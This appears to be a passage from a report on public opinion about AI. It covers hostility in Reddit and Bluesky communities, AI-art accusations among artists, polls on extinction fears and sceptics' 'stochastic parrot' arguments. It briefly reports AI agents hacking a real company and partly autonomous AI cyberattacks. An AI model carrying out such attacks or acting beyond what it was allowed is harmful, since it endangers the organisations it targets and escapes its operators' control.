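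| Type of subreddit | Posts labelled | Toxic | Main target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | AI's opponents (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | AI's supporters (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Zhang and colleagues checked the model against human judges on 766 posts. About a quarter of the posts it labeled toxic were not, and it missed about a fifth of those that were. These errors are too small to explain the sixfold difference between the partisan forums and the general ones. The smaller difference between the pro-AI and anti-AI forums could easily be chance, since individual subreddits varied so much. The study also left out comments and pictures, so it doesn't show how people behave in replies or memes.

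Toxic posts in the largest anti-AI subreddits mostly attacked other people, but in the forum named after clankers, 84% of them attacked AI systems. The toxic share of posts didn't rise with each new product. In March 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator that many people used to imitate the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, posts in the partisan forums rose by 141%, but the toxic share hardly changed. Within the same subreddit, people who posted about practical measures against AI, such as disguising pictures to protect them from image generators, were less likely than others to post abuse.

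Moderators enforce the division between pro-AI and anti-AI forums. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning AI supporters by hand because the bots that usually did it were down. In 2026 a user in a pro-AI subreddit asked why it had no bot to ban members of anti-AI forums. People on each side have also reported the other's posts to Reddit or tried to trigger the site's copyright checks. Members of these forums will meet few people who disagree with them, and many of those encounters will be insulting.

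Art forums with no position on AI in general have also restricted it. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found some that banned AI pictures and others that didn't mention AI, but none whose rules explicitly allowed it. In the forums with a ban, only 0.21% of picture posts had text implying that AI was used. Few people had reason to admit to breaking the rule, so members who wanted to enforce it had to rely on suspicion.

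### Accusations in fan communities

People often misjudge whether a picture is AI-generated. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 12,500 people tried to tell AI-generated pictures from others and were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A false accusation can ruin a working artist's career. A scientific illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that art directors would immediately blacklist anyone caught using AI, and another artist had started recording the making of most works as proof.

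Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 members of a Chinese community where people pay artists to draw anime-style characters. Members settle accusations of AI use with a livestreamed drawing bet, called an AI *duidu*. The accuser challenges the artist in public. If the artist accepts, they agree on a go-between and a stake, which may be an apology or two to three times the price of the commission. If the stake is money, each side gives its share to the go-between. The artist then draws something new to the accuser's specification. Viewers who meet agreed conditions vote on whether the artist could have made the disputed picture without AI, and the go-between pays any money to the winner.

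A good performance shows that the artist can draw, but not that they drew the earlier picture. If the artist declines, people may take the refusal as an admission of guilt. In every finished bet that the 17 described, either the accuser won or somebody called it off. One accused artist later went to the police about online bullying. The researchers interviewed only three accused artists and eleven accusers, so artists may be cleared more often than this suggests.

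The community objected mainly to the deception, not to AI itself. Members were paying for an artist's time and care, and felt cheated if a machine had made the picture. They disagreed about what counted as using AI, including whether an artist could use it for ideas or poses. People can therefore enforce a rule against AI very strictly without having any particular opinion about its future.

### Bluesky and Ethan Mollick

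Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, has a reputation for hostility to AI. In November 2024 a developer published a collection of one million Bluesky posts for other developers to use. According to Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, users replied with obscenities and accusations of theft, and people who worked on AI felt unwelcome. In March 2026 Bluesky's own staff announced Attie, an AI app for designing a personal feed. Within a day, Attie's account became the second most blocked on the network, after Vice-President JD Vance's. By 31 March, 142,695 users had blocked Attie and 2,259 followed it, according to Stronach's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*.

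The number of blocks is higher than the number of people who chose to block Attie. Bluesky users can subscribe to a shared list of accounts and block everyone on it automatically, and several popular lists of AI accounts had added Attie. A user who subscribed long ago, perhaps to avoid AI pictures, would have blocked the app without hearing of it.

Individual users can be more flexible than that figure suggests. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users of Bluesky and Mastodon, a similar network, between June and August 2026. The researchers described seven possible uses of generative AI, such as correcting a post's grammar or making a picture to go with it, and asked what participants thought of each. Hardly anyone was simply for or against. Some welcomed translation, or descriptions of pictures for blind users,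 but doubted that anyone needed AI to write or illustrate posts. One participant said that lower energy use and fair payment for training data could change their mind. Others objected less to a model running on their own computer than to one belonging to Google or Meta. Twelve of the 20 had technical experience with the networks, so the average user may be less inclined to make such distinctions.

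The people Mahinpei and colleagues studied objected to generative AI because of concerns about labour, copyright, the environment, errors, bias and the power of large companies. Extinction was not among the main concerns the paper describes. This is weak evidence that they don't worry about extinction, since questions about spelling and feeds were unlikely to prompt them to mention it.

These norms can discourage people from discussing AI, as they did Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about using AI in work and teaching. He doesn't speak for an AI company or predict catastrophe. In May 2025 he announced that he would limit his posts on Bluesky because "talking about AI here is just really fraught". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* reports that a fairly well-known left-wing journalist replied that perhaps people could chase him off the earth as well.

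Mollick cut back but didn't leave. On 13 November, Mollick (2025) told his followers about the first partly autonomous cyberattacks carried out with AI. Anyone on Bluesky who had blocked him as an AI enthusiast would have missed this, although it was the kind of news that safety campaigners cite. Manton Reece, a software developer, wrote that AI researchers had stayed on X, formerly Twitter, and wouldn't move to a network where people would only criticise them, so each side was left with its own information (Reece, 2025). If he is right, hostile users hear about AI mostly from its critics and may not notice when it improves.

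But this evidence is one professor's retreat and one developer's impression. Bluesky also has a reputation for hostility on other subjects. The investor Mark Cuban complained in June 2025 that its users lacked diversity of thought, according to Fortune's *Bluesky is backfiring* (2025). Mollick might have had a hard time there on any divisive topic.

### What artists and writers say about catastrophe

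Some creators think that talk of very powerful AI is hype. Gita Jackson, a game journalist and co-owner of the website Aftermath, argues this in *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, a reply to the Transformer essay. Jackson says that language models are fancy pattern-matching machines that can't reason, and that AI companies will say whatever helps their profits. Jackson therefore asks who benefits from each claim, and answers that it is mainly the people making money from AI. The article is about what AI can do and doesn't discuss extinction directly, but a reader who accepted Jackson's view of the models and the companies would have little reason to believe a company that warned of it.

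Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and technology critic, calls AI a "word guessing program". He has compared the hope that such programs will become superintelligent to breeding ever faster horses and expecting one to give birth to a locomotive. If he is right, there is no coming superintelligence to fear.

Other creators are afraid of AI. The actor and writer Stephen Fry told a London audience in September 2023 that someone had used AI to clone his voice from his *Harry Potter* audiobooks without his permission. Two years later he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had argued that AI companies should pay the people whose work they train on, signed it too. In his published comment, he complained about AI that imitates people, preys on children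 and hooks everyone on slop to sell advertising, rather than about extinction. Creators who sign safety statements may therefore be expressing older grievances as much as a belief that AI could kill everyone.

The film director James Cameron fears AI but shows little of other artists' hostility towards it. He told Canada's CTV News in July 2023 that he had warned people about AI in 1984 with *The Terminator*, and that he thought its use in weapons was the greatest danger. In the same interview, he doubted that a program could write a script that would move an audience. In 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, while a group of artists was suing the company over its training data.

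Artists can also feel both contempt for AI's work and fear of the technology. When a fan sent the songwriter Nick Cave a ChatGPT lyric in his style in January 2023, Cave replied that the song was bad and a mockery of being human. He also wrote that AI was taking humanity towards either utopia or total destruction, and that nobody could say which. He was partly joking, but he evidently thought AI could write a bad song and still be dangerous.

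The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang regards fear of runaway AI as fear of capitalism. He argued in *The New Yorker* in May 2023 that the doomsday to worry about was companies using AI to ruin the environment and the working class for the sake of their shareholders, rather than a machine that turns the planet into paper clips, a well-known thought experiment about a badly chosen goal. His argument can hold even if AI is dangerous and useful, as long as its owners will do the damage first.

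Nobody appears to have measured how common each of these opinions is among artists, writers or game developers. Famous people's statements are a poor guide, because journalists and campaigners seek out people likely to say something striking, and someone with Cameron's career has less to fear from an image generator than a freelance illustrator does.

Zhang and colleagues' Reddit data give a rough idea of what the hostile forums discuss. Among posts about practical action in the forums devoted to the conflict, 434 mentioned Nightshade, a tool that damages image generators trained on treated pictures, and 62 mentioned Cara, a website for artists that keeps AI pictures out. Two mentioned PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI because of the danger. The team searched mainly for the names of known tools, so they could have missed other discussion of protests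 and campaigns. One of the fifteen anti-AI subreddits, r/AIDangers, is named after the risks of AI and accounted for about 3% of the group's posts.

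## Does disliking AI make people readier to believe it could be catastrophic?

People who dislike a technology tend to judge its risks high and its benefits low. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues called this the affect heuristic, because people answer hard questions about danger from their feelings, or "affect", about the technology. Studies find the same pattern in opinions about various uses of AI. The pattern may well extend to fears of extinction from AI, but the evidence is thin because pollsters nearly always publish hostility to AI and fear of extinction as separate totals.

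### How dislike becomes a judgement of risk

When Slovic and others asked people to rate technologies, participants rated the ones they thought risky as low in benefit. In practice, dangerous things such as surgery are often useful, since people wouldn't otherwise put up with them. In a later experiment, Slovic's group told some participants that nuclear power had great benefits. Those participants tended to judge it less risky, though they had learned nothing new about its safety. Bad news should have the opposite effect, so an illustrator who hears that companies used her drawings without paying may come to think AI is more likely to escape control.

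*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that both AI experts and the public saw less benefit where they saw more risk, perhaps because people prefer not to have mixed feelings. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) measured the strength of this relationship by having participants rate 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.52 with perceived benefit and −0.80 with how positively people rated a statement overall, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

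Those correlations are large, but they are across statements about AI, not across people. If everyone thought AI weapons were dangerous and unpleasant, and AI cancer screening was safe and pleasant, risk and dislike would correlate perfectly across the two uses even though all the respondents had the same opinion of AI. Testing whether people who dislike AI expect more danger than others do requires comparing people. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a small study of Germany and China, found a correlation above 0.4 between negative attitudes to AI, measured by questionnaire, and perceived risk. That would be a fairly strong link, but it wasn't statistically significant in so small a sample, and the risk score was an average over many uses of AI.

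People can also dislike AI without seeing it as dangerous. In *Mapping Public Perception*, people's overall opinion was more strongly related to perceived benefit than to perceived risk (standardised coefficients of 0.67 and −0.49), and *Perception Gaps* found the same order. Some people therefore probably dislike AI mainly because they see no use in it, which gives them no reason to think it could kill anyone.

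### What the public says about catastrophe

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. Of all respondents, 17% thought this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The Russian news agency Interfax reports in *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* that 15% called the risk very small, 7% said there was none and 15% didn't know.

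In the same poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue for the benefits. At least 15% of Americans must therefore have seen a moderate or greater risk to humanity without choosing a pause.

A follow-up added Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. According to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, more than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk, and the share was close to two-thirds in the United States, Canada, Britain and France. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Pew had found less general concern about AI in many other countries than in the United States, so fear of extinction may not closely follow general concern across countries, although the two pollsters asked quite different questions.

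CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll from 16–18 September in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September offered the same choice. In that poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down, and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Politico's 48% for a pause therefore probably includes many people who would accept a slowdown instead.

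In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but not all of them necessarily feared a machine escaping human control. When the poll asked which was more worrying, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. AI safety claims cover both risks, but someone who worries mainly about terrorists using AI might find the idea of a rogue system silly.

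### Why two majorities don't prove a link

The same Quinnipiac poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Comparing that total with the 73% can't show whether people hostile to AI are more likely to fear for human survival, because the two totals are compatible with almost any relationship between the views.

If 53 of 100 people expect more harm than good and 73 are concerned about survival, at least 26 must hold both views, because the two numbers add up to 126, and at most 53 can. If the views were unrelated, 73% of the 53 would be concerned about survival, the same share as in the whole group, so about 39 people would hold both.

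| People holding both views | Concerned about survival, among the hostile | Concerned about survival, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (the minimum) | 49% | 100% |
| 39 (no link) | 73% | 73% |
| 53 (the maximum) | 100% | 43% |

In the top row, people hostile to AI are much less fearful of it than other people are, and in the bottom row they are much more fearful. Quinnipiac's totals would be the same in all three cases. Only a cross-tabulation, a table showing how the same people answered both questions, can show which case is closest to the truth.

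Pollsters rarely publish such a table for extinction. One joint figure comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% expected extinction but didn't name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, so roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding could easily account for that gap. The poll measured priorities, not dislike, but it shows how wrong a guess about the link between two attitudes can be, since most people would surely expect someone who thinks AI will probably end humanity to make it a top issue.

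### Evidence that compares people

A few surveys come closer to testing the link. CBS News found that people who expected AI to cost jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it, while age and party made little difference. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, cites a study in several countries in which people who thought AI threatened employment had more negative attitudes toward it. Both results fit the affect heuristic, but they also fit the simpler idea that someone who expects AI to become very capable will expect both mass unemployment and other dangers, without disliking it.

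Comparing users with non-users gives conflicting answers. Regular users have a better opinion of AI, so if dislike produced fear of extinction, they should be less afraid. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that heavy users worried less about AI in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, conducted in spring 2026. David Brancaccio, the journalist who went through the data, couldn't tell whether familiarity had reassured them or optimists had simply used AI more. The AI fears near the top of Chapman's list were about harm to politics (third) and the economy (seventh).

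In April 2023, however, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of people who had never used one. Late in 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% among all adults, according to results published by MarketingProfs. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the pause letter, tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. People who scored high were more likely than others to call the risks of advanced AI a good reason not to develop it.

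These results are evidence against dislike being the main source of the fear, but they are not decisive. In 2023, people who used AI often were a small and unusual group. Respondents who tick "yes" without reading would also be counted as both frequent users and frightened. And people can know a lot about AI, use it constantly and still resent it.

Academic studies of AI attitudes tend to combine questions about catastrophe with questions about other risks. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, measures perceived risk with four questions, on social, economic, political and existential dangers, and combines them into a single score. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses regression, which estimates how each factor is associated with an outcome while holding the others equal, to test whether trust and perceived risk predict support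 for slowing or banning AI. Its risk measure also has four items, but only one is about extreme risk, and the others come from research on climate change. A combined score is reasonable if people who fear one danger usually fear the rest, but it can't show how closely dislike of AI is associated with fear of extinction in particular.

Averages can also hide groups with opposite views. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) criticises the usual practice of regressing a single attitude on traits such as age and education, because this method can't detect groups who combine their worries in different ways.

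Politics could create a link too, if one party's supporters were more hostile and also more afraid. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October 2026 shows such a pattern. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives these figures:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |
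| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |

The effect of party alone is tiny, however. If the three groups were the same size and, within each one, hostile people were no more afraid than anyone else, 18.7% of the public would hold both views, compared with 18.3% if the views were unrelated. Any strong link between hostility and fear must therefore exist among people of the same party. Other characteristics don't explain much either. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, asked about 16 worries over AI and found that demographics accounted for only 8% of the differences in overall concern.

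Interviewing the same people twice would be the most useful way to test whether disliking AI makes people readier to believe it could be catastrophic. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did so in 2026, when 1,241 adults answered its questions about AI in both the spring and the summer. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), breaks the answers down by party, AI use and age, which doesn't show whether people who were hostile to AI in spring had become more fearful of it by summer. No published panel study appears to have tested that, and no survey seems to have reported an effect size for the link between general dislike of AI and belief that it could cause human extinction.

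### Did fear of extinction rise along with hostility?

If disliking AI makes people more afraid that it will cause extinction, the two should rise and fall together. Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first survey had 20,810 adults (YouGov, 2023), and later ones had between one and two thousand (YouGov, 2023; YouGov, 2024). From December 2024, YouGov (2025) also gives the share who thought AI would affect society negatively.

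| Date | Very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| 2024, earlier survey | 39% | – |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |

Fear of extinction fell for a year and a half and then recovered, and general hostility to AI may have followed a similar path. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Between March and June 2025, fear of extinction rose by six points and negative expectations by seven. Both increases came a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused them. But the margin of error in the June survey was about four points, and with only three readings over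 seven months, the two measures could have moved together by chance.

The decline in American concern during 2023 also suggests that prominent warnings may not be enough to frighten people. Concern was slightly lower in November than in April, although the extinction statement had come out in between. In Britain, however, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people who named AI among the top threats to human survival, after six years of tracking.

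The evidence for the summer of 2026 is weaker, mostly because earlier poll figures are missing. The share of people choosing harm over good in Quinnipiac's polls hardly changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September. If fear of extinction did jump after the July break-in, this kind of hostility didn't rise with it. But it is hard to tell whether fear jumped, because Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for its question about survival, and Politico's poll came only days after Amodei's essay.

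YouGov repeated its question in 2026. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in another poll, from 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

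Democrats also became more hostile to AI over this period, so liberals' growing dislike may have made them more afraid. Or they may have taken both the dislike and the fear from politicians they trust. The July break-in alone is a poor explanation because conservatives could read about it too, although they might have become more worried if Trump hadn't called the warnings a "hoax". The published figures show only that liberals changed their minds at some point between 2023 and September 2026.

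### Are these two separate currents?

Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, saw Politico's results as evidence of how deep negative feeling about AI had become. But it called the fear of extinction and the opposition to data centres "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* combined the two subjects, reporting Politico's figures beside an Associated Press poll in which about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres.

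The October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll favours the first view. It found that 66% opposed building new data centres in the United States and 33% saw a high risk of AI wiping out humanity, so at least half of the opponents didn't see a high risk. The reasons opponents gave pollsters also support this view, as does the growth of opposition in Annenberg's surveys while expectations of AI hardly changed.

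Talking Points Memo was less accurate in saying that Republicans and Democrats differed little on either subject. In October, 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community, and Democrats were also 16 points more likely to see a high risk of extinction. Even in Politico's poll, 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, compared with 17% of Trump voters, although 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain (The Blaze's *Poll*, 2026).

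Opposition to data centres and fear of extinction probably have different causes, even though many people feel both. A resident who joins a campaign over her electricity bill may well meet people there who believe AI will kill everyone. No poll has yet measured whether residents like her come to agree with them.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that its results showed a typical technology panic, with few harms today and a lot of fear about the future. He noted that in every country but Spain, at least a third of respondents used AI rarely or never, and he expected their fear to fade as they gained experience with it. If he is right, the fear comes from frightening stories rather than from grievances about AI. But the 2023 finding that frequent users were more afraid of extinction suggests that the fear might not fade with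 use.

### How wording inflates the figures

The share of Americans who fear extinction depends heavily on what a pollster counts as fear. All the polls in this table are from 2026.

| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
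| Politico, September | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | A high risk of extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction is likely | 27% |

Much of the difference comes from how little a person has to believe to be included in a poll's total. Someone can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about a 1% chance of the end of humanity. In Politico's poll, 26% of respondents chose "moderate", an easy answer for people with no firm opinion. Without them, Politico's total is close to that of the October poll.

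Question wording probably also explains the gap between two YouGov polls from 2023. In August, about three-quarters of voters in both parties agreed that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, the Miami radio station WIOD reported in *Poll* (2023). In November, 43% of adults said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months, and it is very easy to agree that something "could someday" happen.

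When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, about the same share as had said so of AI in June 2025. The broader question should have produced a clearly higher figure, because it covers AI as well as other technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Many respondents are probably reacting to the general idea of a frightening future without having a particular belief about AI.

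Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, especially on subjects they have hardly thought about, a tendency known as acquiescence bias. In YouGov's April 2023 research, a quarter of Americans called an alien invasion a likely cause of human extinction. Some of them may have meant it, but the result suggests that not every "yes" about AI should be taken literally.

Agreement bias can also make dislike and fear of AI look linked when they aren't. Suppose a quarter of respondents say yes to every danger a pollster mentions. Among the rest, half are hostile to AI and half are afraid of extinction, but holding one view makes a person no more or less likely to hold the other. The poll will then show 62.5% hostile, 62.5% afraid and about 44% both, compared with the 39% expected if the answers were unrelated. The habit of saying yes accounts for all of the resulting correlation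 of 0.2. Pollsters can guard against this by making people choose between opposite statements. Quinnipiac did so when it asked whether AI would do more harm than good or more good than harm, but on human survival it only asked people how concerned they were.

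## Do people who think AI does not work dismiss the warnings?

Some prominent critics of generative AI dismiss the warnings. They argue that a language model only predicts words, so it understands nothing and therefore can't be dangerous in the way AI safety campaigners fear. Neither conclusion necessarily follows, and the researchers who made the word-prediction argument famous saw it as a reason to worry about language models. It is unclear how many members of the public reason like these critics, because the available studies mostly cover experts, writers and podcast guests.

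### From parrots to "reverse centaurs"

The best-known academic version of the argument is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru was then a leader of Google's AI ethics team. In December 2020, Gebru announced that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper. The following week, web searches for "large language models" rose from almost nothing to their peak, according to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models and the Future of AI* (2021).

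Bender, Gebru and colleagues start from the idea that language pairs forms with meanings. The written word "bear" is a form, and its meaning has to do with the animal. Training text contains only forms, so a model can learn which words tend to go together but not what they refer to. Its output seems meaningful because readers are used to working out what a speaker intends, and they do this even though the model intends nothing. They call such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

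Bender and a fellow linguist, Alexander Koller, had illustrated this in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands chat through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and starts answering in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But when a bear attacks the other person and they ask how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

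Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that language models would repeat the prejudices in their training text, and that extremists could use them to fill recruitment forums with fake supporters. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". They also wrote that software that convincingly imitates people carries a "risk of extreme harms", though they didn't discuss extinction.

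In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call AI a con that makes money for the people selling it. In a line that Transformer quotes, they predict that AI won't replace your job but will make it "a lot shittier". They also treat predictions of doom and paradise as forms of the same hype, which they say exaggerates what a text generator can do and distracts people from how employers and governments are using it.

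Cory Doctorow took up the same theme in a December 2025 speech based on the manuscript of a book published in June 2026. He uses two terms from automation theory, as Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* explains. A centaur is a person helped by a machine, such as a driver or someone using autocomplete, while a reverse centaur is a person who has to serve the machine. One of his examples of a reverse centaur is a programmer who must check AI-written code that calls a plausibly named but nonexistent software library.

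Doctorow thinks investors' hopes explain why companies accept this. He says AI companies promise investors that a boss can fire you, keep half your salary and pay the AI company the other half (quoted in Willison, 2025). Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse* reports that he thinks the AI will fail at your job but a salesman "can 100 percent convince your boss to fire you".

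Doctorow's argument depends less on AI being useless than it seems to. If AI could do your job, your boss would have even more reason to fire you. In the interview *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, Doctorow (2026) says that what a machine does matters much less than whom it works for and whom it is used against. He told Warzel, in *How to Think About AI Before It's Too Late*, that he uses AI every day for his blog. Pellon (2026), in *The conflation problem*, complains that Doctorow confuses the question of whether AI investment is a bubble with the question of whether AI works. Railways, for instance, attracted reckless investors and still carried passengers.

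### What prediction can and can't rule out

Whether a system that predicts words also understands them depends on what "understand" means. For Bender, understanding requires a link between words and the world, which text alone can't supply. The writer Dan Kagan-Kans objected in *Transformer* that a model probably can't predict text well across millions of different cases without building some internal representation of the world. Gita Jackson replied in *Aftermath* that he gave no evidence for this.

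There is some evidence that a language model can form an internal representation of what its training data describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, although nobody had shown it a board. When they altered this internal record of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. But Othello is far simpler than the real world, so the result doesn't settle whether a chatbot knows what a bear is. Many newer models also train on pictures, so they no longer encounter only words.

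Jackson also argued that simple maths is still simple maths if a computer does it billions of times. The process is still simple, but simple processes can have complicated results, as when natural selection produced eagles.

Even if Bender is right about understanding, a model may still be able to do a particular job. Chess programs don't understand what a king is, yet they beat every human player. Bender has written that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Better performance couldn't disprove that claim, but we also can't use it to predict performance, so finding out what a system can do requires testing it. The octopus story does imply a prediction, but chatbots can now give the sensible advice about sticks and bears that the octopus could not.

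Jackson's own test was to ask how many Rs there are in "strawberry", which chatbots have often got wrong. Models receive text as tokens, so a model may get "strawberry" as two or three chunks rather than as separate letters. The failure is real, but it is little evidence of whether the same model can write a computer program.

By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI could do difficult work but was unreliable. In April, LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) cited a new model, Mythos, as a sign that companies had begun to consider some of their products too powerful to release publicly. In July, OpenAI agents hacked a real company, Hugging Face. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments in hundreds of podcast interviews, and two human reviewers had no reservations about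 196 of the 200 results they checked. But the language model that labelled Reddit posts for Zhang and colleagues was much less accurate. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, found the chatbot Claude a good editor but thought relying on it could be disastrous for an inexperienced writer. Pellon cites studies that found productivity gains of 14–55% on specific tasks but warns that these may not extend to other work. Doctorow says AI experiments fail at 95% of the companies that try them, as Futurism reports, though a company can fail to profit from a tool that works.

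A weak system can still be dangerous. The software that got a man arrested did so by translating badly. Most extinction warnings are about future systems, so the failings of today's models weaken those warnings only if later models will have the same failings. Predictions that progress is about to stop have a poor record. Kagan-Kans points out that the left-wing magazine *n+1* published one in autumn 2025, weeks before Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a stronger model.

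Doctorow's comparison with breeding horses in the hope of getting a locomotive is also a forecast. He could be right that better word prediction will never lead to superintelligence. But companies no longer train models only to predict words. They also use reinforcement learning to train them to complete tasks.

Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that ability alone doesn't make AI a threat to humanity. A capable system would also have to pursue a harmful goal, or serve someone who has one, and people would have to fail to stop it. Even people who are very impressed by AI can think that unlikely.

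### Harm from systems people trust too much

The most convincing sceptical position is that AI is dangerous because it is unreliable and people trust it anyway. Bender, Gebru and colleagues worried that readers would trust fluent text as they normally trust a speaker, although nobody was accountable for its truth. Doctorow describes a related problem, in which bosses replace some workers with AI and leave the others, his "reverse centaurs", to catch its mistakes. Kelly Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, opens an interview with the technology writer Brian Merchant by asking what happens when a technology can remake the world without working particularly well.

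More accurate AI can make this problem worse. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's AI makes mistakes in 200 of every 1,000 cases. The doctors know it is unreliable, so they check every case and catch 95% of the mistakes, missing 10. A later version makes only 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases. The doctors come to trust it and check only one case in ten, so they catch about 2 mistakes and miss 18, and nearly twice as many patients are harmed as before.

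When the stakes are high, misplaced trust in AI could cause a catastrophe. For example, an officer might act on an AI's false warning of a missile attack. People who think chatbots are stupid have good reason to fear this, but much less reason to fear an AI that outwits its makers. If they are consistent, they will accept some AI safety claims and reject others, and a poll limited to extinction will record only the rejection.

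A fan of Doctorow's who had recently finished an AI safety course saw this common ground. The fan welcomed the book in a 2026 review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, but disputed Doctorow's claim that AI risk is an invention. The reviewer disclosed that a GPT model had drafted that part of the rebuttal.

### Is the left "missing out on AI"?

Writers on the left have argued about whether their own side takes AI seriously enough. In a January 2024 cover story for the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely made an early case that the left should worry about AI causing human extinction.

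Lovely began with the left's usual suspicion of business. An AI that could do any job would be an employer's ideal worker, since it would need no wages or breaks and could never unionize. Companies therefore have a strong motive to build one, and they are already good at continuing profitable activities that endanger other people. Lovely thought the dispute between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms hid a more important division, between people who want AI to make more money and people who want it to be more humane.

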